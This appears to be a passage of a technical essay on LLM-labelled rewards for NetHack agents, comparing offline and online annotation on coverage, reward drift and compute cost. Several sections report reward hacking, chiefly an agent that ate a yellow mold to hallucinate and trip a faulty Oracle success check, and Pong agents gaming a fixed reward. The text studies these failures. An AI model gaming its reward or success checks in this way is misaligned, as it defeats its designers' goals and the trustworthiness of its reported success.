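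Some of this applies to Motif. The theorem assumes that the environment's response to actions is known. Motif's agent can learn this by playing, so its dataset only has to cover the reward. Motif also compares single observations, which are easier to cover than whole trajectories. In one of Zhan and colleagues' constructed examples, each step is at most twice as frequent under the target policy as in the data, but over ten steps the ratio for a whole trajectory reaches $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. They prove that covering individual steps is not enough when the labels compare trajectories, a problem that doesn't arise when the reward is learned from single messages.

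Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit Motif and ONI badly. The theorem requires the true reward to be among the functions the model can represent, but a network that takes only messages as input can't represent a reward that depends on the character's health. It also assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, whereas Llama 2's bias toward long messages is a systematic error. ONI fits the theorem less well than Motif does, because the theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed source and ONI's agent changes throughout the run.

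The most important difference is how the methods use the reward to find a policy. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these. This cautious approach is known as pessimism. Motif trains the agent on the reward function that fits best.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that this can fail even when coverage is good. In their four-action example, a policy that picks the best action according to the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons are used to fit the reward. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The best-fitting reward is risky because an option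 that appears in very few comparisons can get a high score by luck, and the policy then chooses it. In NetHack, a rare message that happened to win its only comparison could be overrated in the same way. Motif's threshold doesn't prevent this because it removes only low scores, though the episodic count limits the damage.

The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about which policies a fixed dataset can support. It gives no guarantee for Motif's reward, because Motif doesn't use the cautious algorithm that the proof relies on. That algorithm is also hard to run exactly. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces the algorithm's set of reward functions with a game between a policy and a model, which is practical enough for continuous control tasks. Its guarantee still assumes that the data cover the relevant trajectories.

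Theory also suggests a better way to choose pairs than drawing them at random. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing options whose difference the earlier comparisons cover poorly. The annotator could do this online or with a fixed dataset. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a method that picks the most uncertain pairs from stored trajectories. Its error bound is no worse than with random pairs, and may be better. The bound still includes a term for how well the dataset covers the reward, because choosing pairs carefully can't add events missing from the dataset.

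### Checking coverage in practice

The simplest check during a run is to plot the share of the agent's captions that have no label. This share should be calculated both over all captions and over distinct captions, leaving out blank ones, which would otherwise dominate the count. Suppose an episode has 200 captions, of which 180 are repeats of 20 labelled captions and the other 20 are all different and unlabelled. Then 10% of all captions have no label, but 50% of distinct captions have none. The second figure better reflects the effect on the agent's reward, because the episodic count gives most of the reward to the first appearance of each caption.

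With a fixed dataset, a rising share means the agent is leaving the part of the game that the labels cover. In an online run, it means the agent is finding new captions faster than the annotator can label them. If the number of different captions stops growing, the agent may have stopped exploring, as in the run that levelled off at 70,000.

A few other checks are also cheap:

- Before training the agent, fit the reward model to pairs from the recorded agents' early stages and test it on pairs from their later stages. A much higher loss on the later pairs suggests that the reward won't carry over to a better player.
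- Count how many labelled pairs include each of the agent's 100 most common captions. This would have revealed the problem with storing each caption once.
- After cutting a dataset, compare it with a random sample of the same size, so that the effect of having fewer pairs doesn't pass for an effect of lower coverage.
- Every so often, take the 1,000 unlabelled captions that earned the most reward and send them to the annotator. At ONI's usual rate for single captions this takes less than two minutes, and it works for a fixed reward too. If the annotator calls many of them unhelpful, the agent is learning from the reward model's mistakes.

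## Keeping the reward valid as the agent changes

Training teaches an agent to seek whatever its reward model scores highest, including messages that the model overrates. Online annotation can correct these scores, but it introduces other problems. Some failures can happen with either offline or online annotation, including the best-known one in NetHack, where an agent completed the Oracle task by making its character hallucinate.

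### How a fixed reward goes wrong

Suppose a trained agent meets 100 new kinds of message, all worthless, and the reward model estimates their scores with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The average score will be about zero, but the highest will probably be around 2.5, which is more than the reward for finding a hidden door in the earlier example. The agent would lose little if it met these messages at random, but reinforcement learning makes it repeat whatever earned a reward, so it keeps going back to the overrated ones.

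This is a common cause of reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the learned reward without achieving what its designers wanted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift, because optimisation moves the policy into regions where few preference labels constrain the reward model.

Motif's episodic count helps less when the reward model overrates a group of similar messages than when it overrates only one. For example, if the model overrates every message about a monster's bite, the agent can collect a full reward for each kind of monster that bites it.

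In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a fixed reward by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, rather than throughout it as they usually did. A program generated the labels from the true reward, so human mistakes can't explain the result. The team used 700 labels for each simulated robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game.

The variant did poorly. On Pong, it sometimes produced agents that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers attributed this to the agent's behaviour changing during training while the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably contained many misses and very few winning shots.

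"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) concluded that human feedback in general has to be collected throughout training. Motif's results suggest this is too broad, at least for feedback from a language model, because Motif trains good agents with a fixed reward. But Motif's dataset is far larger than the one in the 2017 paper's Pong test, and it covers ten stages of another agent's training. The Pong result is therefore better evidence against labelling only a beginner's play than against labelling before training.

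### Why low error on the training data is not enough

A validation set drawn from the same data as the training set may not reveal the problem. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows why. They study language models trained on a reward learned from human feedback, but the same argument works for game messages. Let $J_\phi(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ according to the reward model, and $J^\star(\pi)$ its average true reward, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Then

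$$|J_\phi(\pi) - J^\star(\pi)| \le C_\pi \sqrt{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it trained on, and $C_\pi$ measures how far the policy's observations have moved from that distribution. $C_\pi$ is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between each observation's share of the policy's play and its share of the training data. It is 1 if the two distributions are the same.

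Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one worthless message, which it scores as 1. If this message makes up 1 in 10,000 training observations, $L$ is only 0.0001.

| The message's share of the agent's play | $C_\pi$ | Bound on the error | Actual error in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Half | about 50 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reward model and its validation error are the same in both rows. Only the agent has changed, and in the second row half of its observations earn a reward they don't deserve. However small $L$ is, as long as it isn't zero, a rare enough mistake can have this effect. (Motif's count would prevent this exact case, but a family of overrated messages could have a similar effect.)

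A low $L$ guarantees good behaviour if it is small enough relative to the rarest observation's share of the training data. If every possible observation makes up at least a share $p$ of that data, $C_\pi$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{p}$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, an $L$ of one in a million keeps the error to at most 0.1 for every policy. The policy that the reward model scores highest is then within 0.2 of the best possible true reward, because its score can be at most 0.1 too high and the best policy's score at most 0.1 too low.

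NetHack doesn't meet this condition. Many of its messages never appear in a dataset of early play, which makes $p$ zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Nobody can measure $L$ from preference labels, because it compares the reward model with the true reward. The bound also covers the worst case, so an agent can go far beyond the training data and still get sensible rewards if the network generalises well.

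Language-model training usually keeps $C_\pi$ low by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. This penalty would make little sense for Motif or ONI, whose agents start by playing at random and have to change almost completely.

### When the reward moves during training

Online annotation can correct an overrated message, but it also makes the reward less stable. In ONI's ranking version, much of this instability comes from the running mean and standard deviation used to normalise the scores. The table tracks one caption whose raw score stays at 2.

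| Running mean | Standard deviation | Reward on first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0 |

The caption describes the same event throughout, and the reward model still gives it the same raw score. It loses its reward because the mean has risen above that score. A caption with a raw score of 4 would still earn 1.9 in the last row, so a rising mean can push the agent toward events that score higher. It can also remove the reward for common but necessary steps, such as opening doors.

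The mean rises as the agent improves, because good messages make up more of its experience. This effect is milder in NetHack than in the table, since most screens are blank. Suppose good messages score 2 and every other screen scores 0. If 10% of screens have good messages, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so each good message gets a reward of 3. If the agent doubles their share to 20%, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so each one gets only 2. The average reward per step, before the episodic count is applied, therefore rises by only a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, even though the agent finds good messages twice as often.

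Updates to the reward model can cause larger jumps in the scores. Preference labels don't fix the scores' zero point, so further training can raise or lower all the raw scores together. Normalisation removes this shift only after the running mean has caught up. A sudden rise of 1.5 in every score would temporarily earn blank screens a reward, and a sudden fall of 2 would earn good messages nothing until the mean adjusted.

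Retrieval gives a much steadier reward than classification. Before the episodic count is applied, a caption's reward under retrieval changes at most once, from 0 to 1, when a helpful label arrives. Under classification, it can switch between 0 and 1 several times as the network learns, though this should happen less often once the network's outputs settle near those values.

### Value estimates that lag behind

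A changing reward also affects how the agent learns from its own play. PPO trains a value network $V$ to predict how much reward will follow an observation. In simplified form, the policy update depends on the difference between the reward $G$ that actually followed and this prediction:

$$A = G - V(o_t).$$

The update makes the agent's action more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. Suppose an agent has been earning 10 per episode and $V$ has learned to predict 10. The running mean then rises, and the same play earns 6. Until $V$ adjusts, $A$ is about −4, so training discourages actions that are as useful as before. Many versions of PPO subtract the average of $A$ over each batch, which cancels a drop that affects all actions equally but not one that affects, say, fighting more than exploring.

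ONI has no old rewards to relabel, but the weights of its value network still reflect earlier rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, because they wanted algorithms that would still work as the reward changed. For their robot tasks, they also adjusted a bonus that encourages varied actions, because the algorithm might otherwise explore too little after the reward changed.

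Zheng and colleagues don't measure how much the changing reward slows ONI down. They could test this by saving the reward model at the end of a run, freezing it and its normalisation, and training a new agent on it from scratch. If the new agent learned faster, the difference would show the combined slowdown from missing early labels and a changing reward. Training a second new agent while replaying the original run's sequence of reward models would help separate the two effects.

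### Early labels and old labels

At the beginning of an online run, the reward model has few labels, and they all describe the behaviour of an agent that has barely trained. ONI delays updates to help keep the reward model from memorising these labels. Christiano's group took several other precautions. On Atari, they collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs before the agent started learning. They did this to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

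They also checked for memorisation throughout the run. They trained several reward models and held back about 37% of the labels from each as a validation set. They adjusted the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that a model was memorising its labels. ONI could use the same rule, though captions that appear in both sets would make the validation loss misleadingly low.

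The labelling rate in their Atari runs fell to about half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. This gave them a reasonable reward early on and left some labels for later behaviour. ONI's annotator works at roughly the same rate throughout, which probably suits NetHack better because a good agent keeps finding new messages.

New labels have little effect if old ones greatly outnumber them. Christiano's group therefore trained the Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels. However, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that keeping all the old labels worked much better than the alternatives they tried. In each of four rounds, they collected 1,000 new comparisons of a small language model's answers, trained a new reward model and then used it to train the language model. A much larger reward model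 supplied the labels and acted as the true reward.

These findings are less contradictory than they seem because the datasets differ so much in size. After four rounds of 1,000 labels, the newest round makes up a quarter of the data even if all labels are kept. In ONI's ranking version, the latest 1,000 labels might be one part in several hundred. Keeping all the labels but sampling recent ones more often would be a reasonable compromise, though neither study tests it in NetHack.

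Wolf and colleagues also found that repeated labelling reduced overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising without a matching gain in the true one. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, while versions that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. ONI's agent trains continuously throughout the run, so correcting the reward may not undo behaviour the agent has already learned from a faulty one. These results come from a small text model and are only indirect evidence about a NetHack agent, but Christiano's group tried to avoid the same risk by training the reward model first.

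### The agent chooses its own data

Because the reward influences which captions the annotator labels next, some mistakes are easier to correct than others in an online run.

If ONI's ranking version overrates a caption, the agent seeks it out and adds more copies of it to the list of captions. The annotator then compares it with other captions more often, which should lower its score. The retrieval and classification versions lack this correction because they never relabel a caption.

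An underrated message is harder to correct. Suppose the first few messages about altars get low scores. The agent then has no reason to look for altars, so the list gains few new messages about them and the low scores persist. ONI's reward is never negative, which helps a little because the agent isn't punished for finding an altar by accident, but it still has no incentive to return.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this problem for language models. It bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward in terms of the reward's error on the labelled examples and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is small only if the labelled examples cover a whole path of policies, from the one that the learned reward produces to the one that the true reward would produce. Labels from the agent's own play cover the start of this path well, but they may miss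 the end completely if the better policy would spend its time at altars that this agent never visits.

The proposed remedy is to choose examples that cover the range of rewards that might be correct. An online NetHack system could similarly add captions from human games or a separate exploring agent to its queue.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on a combination of Motif's intrinsic reward and the task reward. These agents succeeded on the Oracle task about 30% of the time, but they almost never went past the first level, even though the Oracle is more than five levels down.

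The agent had learned to survive there for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as characters from other parts of the game. The agent then waited for a monster to approach and stayed near it without fighting back if attacked. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment only checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it ended the episode as a success and gave the reward of 50.

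Motif's ranking of messages suggests how the intrinsic reward could have helped. Besides messages about kills, the highly preferred ones include two prompts that offer the player a corpse to eat. The agent could have learned to kill monsters and eat them for the intrinsic reward, hallucinated by accident, and then learned the rest from the task reward. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and standing peacefully beside a monster is quite unlike the behaviour that the intrinsic reward usually encourages.

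Klissarov's group calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produce unwanted behaviour when combined. Agents trained only on the task reward never discovered the trick, and agents trained only on Motif's reward played cautiously and much more like people. On the Score task, for instance, an agent trained on the game score killed its own pet 99% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained only on Motif's reward, though that figure varied widely between runs.

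The name is useful, but it can suggest that both rewards were sound, when the task's success check was faulty from the beginning. An agent trained on that check alone did no harm because it couldn't survive long enough or act in complex enough ways to reach the fault. Motif's reward gave the agent those skills.

The wording of the prompt also made a difference. In a second version, the researchers asked the annotator to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message most likely to show improvement towards the goal. They also called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the combined rewards, the agent trained on these labels went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. It isn't clear which change mattered, since the researchers made several at once. Neither prompt mentions hallucination or the Oracle.

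The "oracle-sober" version of the task corrects the success check by requiring the agent to stand beside the Oracle while not hallucinating. With both rewards, Motif's agent still solved this version some of the time, but less often than the original. So the intrinsic reward does help an agent reach the real Oracle, but the 30% figure overstates how much.

The fault also makes other results on the original task harder to interpret. Agents found the Oracle much more consistently with labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than from the smaller versions. A better annotator may produce better explorers, or it may produce agents more capable of using the trick. Zheng and colleagues kept the original task for completeness, noting that it was still a hard problem with sparse reward. Their agents could also eat, and the paper reports success rates without checking for hallucination. Differences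 between methods on this task may therefore partly reflect how often their agents hallucinate.

### Would online labels have prevented it?

Labeling these messages again would most likely produce the same labels, because the annotator reads only the captions. In a caption, killing a yellow mold looks like any other kill, and a prompt to eat its corpse looks like any other meal. The false Oracle appears on the map, which the annotator never sees.

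Even an annotator that recognised the trick could do little to stop it, because a low score only reduces the intrinsic reward to zero. With Motif's weights, a successful episode adds 50 × 10 = 500 to the agent's reward, while a new message with a normalised score of 2 adds 0.2. An agent that had found a way to get the 500 would therefore keep using it even if it lost a few rewards of 0.2.

Online labels might still have changed whether the agent found the trick, as the reworded prompt did. An ONI run has a different reward at each stage, which could lead the agent down the stairs before it eats a yellow mold. But that would be luck, and the agent could find the trick in a different run. Correcting the success check is much more reliable, and it works with either kind of annotation.

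### Telling the failures apart

More labels can correct the reward model's mistakes about captions if the annotator judges those captions well. They can't correct the annotator's biases, add information missing from the captions or fix the task reward. The table lists how each failure would usually show up. In the last column, "accuracy" means how often the reward model predicts the annotator's label on pairs it hasn't trained on.

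| Failure | Do online labels help? | Training curves | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds overrated new messages | Yes, once the annotator labels them | Intrinsic reward rises while game progress stalls | High on old pairs, low on the agent's recent ones |
| The model memorises early labels | Yes, as more arrive | Intrinsic reward is erratic early in the run | Much lower than accuracy on the training pairs |
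| The agent avoids underrated events | Only if captions also come from elsewhere | Progress levels off without an obvious fault | High, because the missing events aren't in the test |
| Normalisation shifts | No, online annotation causes this | Intrinsic reward falls while game progress holds steady | Unchanged |
| The annotator has a bias, such as favouring long messages | No | Intrinsic reward rises while game progress stalls | High on both old and recent pairs |
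| The caption leaves out something important | No | The agent does well in some situations and badly in similar-looking ones | Often high |
| The success check is faulty | No | Success rises, but other measures don't fit | Unchanged |

Training curves look the same whether the reward model overrates some messages or the annotator is biased, so the best way to distinguish the two is to measure the model's accuracy on the agent's recent captions. Suppose the model correctly predicts 85% of the labels on held-out pairs from its original dataset but only 60% on pairs from the agent's latest play. The model hasn't kept up with the agent, and new labels should help. If both figures are 85% and the agent still plays badly, the model is predicting the labels well and the fault is somewhere else. A person then needs to read some of the labels, because comparing the model with the annotator's own labels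 can't reveal the annotator's bias.

An online run can perform this test with little extra work. Each time new labels arrive, the program can compare them with the reward model's predictions before adding them to the training data. The resulting accuracy shows how well the model handles newly labeled captions. With a fixed reward, the same test requires extra calls to the annotator.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends monitoring calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of captions a 90% chance of winning, about nine in ten should win. If only six in ten win among recent captions, the model is overconfident about unfamiliar messages, and the agent may already be exploiting this.

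Training curves need careful reading when the reward is learned online. In ONI's ranking version, an intrinsic reward of 2 near the start of a run and 2 near the end can reflect very different play, because the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it have changed. Scoring the whole run with a saved copy of the reward model, with its normalisation frozen, puts all the values on one scale. Plain counts from the game are better still, since they don't depend on a learned reward. For the Oracle task, plotting the deepest level reached next to the success rate would have made the exploit obvious immediately, because the success rate was 30% even though the agent hardly ever left the first level.

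## What each pipeline costs

An online run needs an extra graphics processor (GPU) for the annotator throughout. Offline annotation takes a lot of compute before the first agent starts training, but adds almost none for each later agent that uses the same labels. Which method uses less compute therefore depends mostly on how many agents the researchers plan to train. The budgets below are in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and involve two Nvidia models, the V100 and the newer, faster A100.

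### The budget of an online run

Without annotation, Sample Factory runs NetHack at about 32,000 steps a second on one A100 and 48 CPUs. Zheng and colleagues measured 30,000 steps a second with annotation and 26,000 when ONI also trains a classifier.

| Set-up | Steps a second | Hours for 2 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 32,000 | 17.4 |
| ONI, retrieval | 30,000 | 18.5 |
| ONI, classification | 26,000 | 21.4 |

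The reported time for a full run is 19 to 20 hours, which falls between the last two rows of the table. In that time, a second A100 running Llama 3.1 8B labels about 810,000 captions, or 11 to 12 a second. The labeled captions amount to about 0.04% of the agent's steps, or usually no more than 0.02% if the annotator runs on a V100 instead.

Classification makes a run 4 hours longer, and the annotator's A100 adds another 19 or 20 GPU-hours. In total, a run uses about 39 A100-hours, more than twice as many as a run without annotation.

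Zheng's group started a new annotator server for every run, so the annotators' total GPU time grew with the number of runs. Their main results cover three versions of ONI. Each version had five runs on each of four tasks and five more without any task reward, which makes 75 runs in total. If every server used an A100, the annotators alone took roughly 1,460 A100-hours.

### The budget of an offline dataset

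The code release for Motif includes rough estimates of how long it takes to label 100,000 pairs on V100s. Klissarov and colleagues used 500,000 pairs for most of their results, so the last column shows the estimates multiplied by five.

| Annotator | GPU-hours for 100,000 pairs | GPU-hours for 500,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 160 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72 | 360 |

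The 70-billion-parameter model runs on eight V100s, so 360 GPU-hours would take 45 hours on one eight-GPU machine. It has ten times as many parameters as the smallest model but, surprisingly, takes only 2.25 times as many GPU-hours. These estimates could easily be fairly inaccurate.

Labelling the dataset takes about half a million calls to the annotator, since retries roughly offset the calls saved on identical messages. At the estimated rates, the eight published sets of labels would have taken about 2,500 V100-hours.

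The number of environment steps needed to collect the observations is less clear. Zheng and colleagues count 1 billion, but Klissarov and colleagues trained the recorded agent for 1 billion steps with each of 10 random seeds, for a total of 10 billion.

The dataset's 10 million observations support the larger figure. They average 1,000 per episode if all ten seeds contributed. One seed would have supplied only 1,000 episodes averaging 10,000 steps each, which is hard to believe of an agent that rushes down the dungeon into danger.

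The collection used about 10 billion steps, split across ten training runs of 1 billion each. One run might have been enough, because it would supply around 1 million observations, and the code release suggests that 100,000 pairs, which contain at most 200,000 observations, should roughly reproduce most of the results. However, Klissarov's group didn't test a dataset from a single seed, which would lack the variety that comes from training several agents.

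Motif's agents train at about 20,000 steps a second on one V100 and 20 processor cores. At that speed, 1 billion steps take 14 hours and 10 billion take 139. Nearly all of this time goes into training the recorded agents, since the observations in the dataset are only 0.1% of 10 billion steps. A group that already has a trained agent could record a similar number of observations in under ten minutes at the same speed, but would have none from earlier in the agent's training.

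### Larger annotators and more labels

In Motif, larger versions of Llama 2 led to better agents, so labelling with the 70B model was worth the extra compute. Zheng and colleagues found no advantage from the larger Llama 3.1 model when they reran Motif, so they used the 8B model for ONI. A newer small model probably contains enough knowledge to label messages from the early game, and further knowledge makes little difference.

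The rerun used only five training runs for each model, so it could have missed a modest difference. The two groups' comparisons share only the Oracle task, and an agent can succeed at it by hallucinating. Harder judgements may still need a larger model. Klissarov's group chose Llama 3.1 70B for *MaestroMotif*, whose annotator has to judge five skills.

Zheng's group tested Motif with both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model. Offline annotation can therefore use the smaller model too, at least on these tasks, and a comparison that assumes the larger model for Motif and the smaller one for ONI overstates the cost of offline annotation.

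Collecting more labels didn't clearly improve the agents. When Zheng and colleagues gave the annotator four V100s instead of one, it produced only twice as many labels, so each label took twice as much GPU time, and the agents weren't significantly better. A separate test of classification compared a V100 with an A100, which labels about twice as fast, and the agents again performed similarly.

One V100 is therefore probably enough for ONI on these tasks. Classification may need even less, since it worked with a hundredth of the usual labels. An A100 could produce that many labels in about 12 minutes, although the labeling would have to be spread across the run to cover the agent's later play.

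### How many runs it takes to break even

Suppose a group trains $K$ agents using $P$ different prompts. Let $C$ be the cost of collecting a dataset, $A$ the cost of labelling it for one prompt, $T$ the cost of training one agent, and $a$ the cost of the annotator in one online run. The totals are

$$\text{offline} = C + PA + KT, \qquad \text{online} = K(T + a).$$

If training costs the same in both pipelines, $T$ cancels out, and the totals are equal when

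$$K^* = \frac{C + PA}{a}.$$

Offline annotation is cheaper for more than $K^*$ runs. The worked example below uses one prompt and these assumptions:

- Each online run keeps one A100 busy with annotation for 19.5 hours, so $a = 19.5$.
- The recorded agents train at 32,000 steps a second, so collection takes 9 A100-hours for 1 billion steps and 87 for 10 billion.
- One A100-hour is worth two V100-hours, because ONI's annotator labels about twice as many captions on an A100. Labelling with Llama 2 70B then takes 180 A100-hours.
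- Llama 3.1 8B takes twice as long to label a pair as a single caption. Labelling 500,000 pairs then takes 24 A100-hours.
- Training the offline reward model costs nothing, and both pipelines produce equally good agents.

The assumption that a pair takes twice as long to annotate as a single caption is a guess. Zheng's group reports that pairs take longer, and the published answers for pairs are several paragraphs long, while ONI's prompt for single captions specifies a one-sentence analysis.

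| Offline annotator | Collection steps | Collection cost | Labelling cost | Total before training | Offline is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 10 billion | 87 | 180 | 267 | 14 runs |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 billion | 9 | 180 | 189 | 10 runs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 billion | 87 | 24 | 111 | 6 runs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 billion | 9 | 24 | 33 | 2 runs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, using existing recordings | 0 | 24 | 24 | 2 runs |

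Online annotation takes 19.5 A100-hours for one run and 195 for ten. For one run, it uses the least compute in every row. For ten runs, it uses more than either offline option with the small annotator, about the same as offline annotation with Llama 2 70B and 1 billion collection steps, and less than the same model with 10 billion.

A research project rarely trains just one agent. One result usually needs about five runs to measure the variation between seeds, and tuning requires more runs. Klissarov and colleagues used ten seeds for each of their main results, so they used one set of labels to train dozens of agents. For a project of that size, offline annotation costs less in every row of the table.

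Online annotation always uses fewer environment steps, because it needs no separate data collection. For one agent, ONI uses 2 billion steps and Motif uses 3 billion or 12 billion, depending on which figure for data collection is right. For ten agents, ONI uses 20 billion and Motif uses 21 billion or 30 billion. The relative gap shrinks as more agents share the dataset.

### Changing the prompt

With offline annotation, each new prompt requires labelling the dataset again, but not collecting it again. Changing the prompt between online runs adds no labelling, because every run needs its own labels anyway.

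Suppose a group tries six prompts, using Llama 3.1 8B and 10 billion collection steps. The offline pipeline uses 87 + 6 × 24 = 231 A100-hours before training. Online annotation uses 117 A100-hours if the group trains one agent per prompt. With five agents per prompt, the online figure rises to 585 and the offline figure stays at 231. Online annotation therefore needs less compute for trying many prompts once, but more for testing each prompt with several agents.

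With offline annotation, researchers can also reject a bad prompt after looking at the message ranking it produces. This takes the 24 hours needed to label the dataset, or much less if they label only a sample. In an online run, they may not notice the problem until they have used much of the full 39 A100-hours.

The comparison between offline and online annotation changes again when a single agent needs several rewards. *MaestroMotif* trained a single network on all five skills in one run. An online version would have to label each caption for up to five prompts while the agent trains. One annotation GPU would then label only a fifth as many captions, while using five would take about 98 A100-hours per run.

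### Reusing labels between online runs

The formula treats each online run as if it started with no labels, as ONI's runs do. But the annotator doesn't change, so if one run has already labelled "You kill the newt!", another run with the same prompt can reuse the label. If a fraction $h$ of the captions that would go to the annotator already have a stored label, the total annotation cost becomes

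$$a\,\big[\,1 + (K-1)(1-h)\,\big].$$

With $h = 0.8$ and ten runs, this is 19.5 × 2.8, or about 55 A100-hours instead of 195. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the captions overlap between runs. The overlap is probably high in the early game, where the same messages recur, and lower for agents that get further.

The saving also depends on using the GPU for other work when there is nothing to label, because a reserved machine costs the same whether or not the annotator is running.

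Reusing labels can make runs harder to compare. A run that starts with 800,000 labels gets useful rewards from its first step, while the run that produced those labels got useful rewards only later, so researchers shouldn't treat the two as repetitions of the same experiment. To avoid this, they could store labels during early tuning and start all the final runs from the same set.

### Waiting for the first agent

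How long researchers wait depends on more than GPU-hours. On Motif's hardware, collection takes 14 hours if ten V100s train the ten recorded agents in parallel, and labelling with Llama 2 70B takes 45 hours on one eight-GPU machine. Training an agent for 2 billion steps takes another 28 hours. The first agent is therefore ready after about 87 hours, compared with 19 to 20 hours for ONI.

Much of this difference comes from older GPUs and a larger annotator. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ten A100s for collection and eight for labelling, the same three stages would take about 9, 3 and 17 hours, or 29 in total. More machines can shorten labelling further because each pair can be labelled independently, but they can't shorten collection in the same way because each recorded agent has to train for 1 billion steps in order.

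Later agents with the same prompt don't have to wait for collection or labelling, so they finish slightly sooner than ONI's.

### Faster annotators and slower environments

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the A100 from 2020, so a group starting in 2026 would expect to label captions faster. Labelling already sped up between the two NetHack papers. Llama 2 7B labelled about 0.9 pairs a second for Motif, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled up to 5.7 single captions a second for ONI, both on a V100. Even if a pair takes twice as long as a single caption, that is about a threefold improvement. Shorter answers, the newer model and better software may all have contributed.

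Faster annotation can favour either pipeline, depending on how the researchers use the extra speed. If the annotator becomes ten times faster and everything else stays the same, labelling Motif's dataset with the small model takes 2.4 A100-hours instead of 24. The table shows when offline annotation takes less compute than online annotation.

| Collection steps | Each online run has its own GPU for annotation | Ten online runs share one |
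|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | From 1 run | From 6 runs |
| 10 billion | From 5 runs | From 46 runs |

If every online run keeps its own GPU, the faster annotator produces more labels at the same cost, but extra labels have shown no clear benefit. If ten runs share the GPU, each gets as many labels as before for a tenth of the GPU cost. Data collection then becomes the main cost in the comparison, and a better language model doesn't reduce it. Paying a provider per call would have a similar effect to sharing, because the group wouldn't pay for idle time.

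Shortening the answers is a simpler way to reduce the cost. Motif prompts the model to describe what it knows about NetHack before every label. In the two published examples, this description is identical and takes up a quarter to a third of each answer. Writing it once and including it in the prompt would avoid generating it half a million times, and probably wouldn't change the labels much.

Collecting data in NetHack takes unusually little compute because the game runs so fast. In a simulator that runs at 320 steps a second, a hundredth of NetHack's speed, collecting 1 billion steps would take 868 GPU-hours, or 36 times the compute needed to label 500,000 pairs with the small model. A group with such a simulator and no recordings would save a lot of compute by labelling online. If it had suitable recordings, it would need compute only for the labels, and offline annotation could use less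 than online annotation from the second run.

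## Which pipeline explores better

The published results show no clear winner. In the one direct comparison, ONI's classification version did about as well as Motif on three of four NetHack tasks and worse on the fourth. When the agents trained without task reward, the classification version made more progress than Motif on three of four measures. However, the two systems differ in several ways besides the timing of the labels. A much simpler reward with no annotator also did nearly as well on the same tasks.

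### Rewards for events that lead somewhere

Novelty bonuses reward whatever is rare, useful or not, while a language model's judgements can favour events that tend to lead to progress. For example, Motif's reward model gives one of its highest scores to the message "The door opens", although doors are common and opening one achieves nothing by itself. Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward and note that people who train agents by hand also give rewards in anticipation.

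An example shows why this helps. Suppose an agent has to find a hidden door, then a staircase, then a second staircase. Acting at random, it has a one in ten chance of completing each stage it reaches. It then completes all three in about one episode in 1,000, so a reward given only at the end leaves it almost nothing to learn from. If each stage earns a reward, the agent is rewarded for finding the door in about one episode in ten and can learn from that. Once it finds the door reliably, it finds the first staircase in about one episode in ten and can learn that stage in the same way.

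A reward like this resembles a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, cites a high correlation between value functions and rewards based on language-model feedback as a sign that these rewards help agents connect actions with later results.

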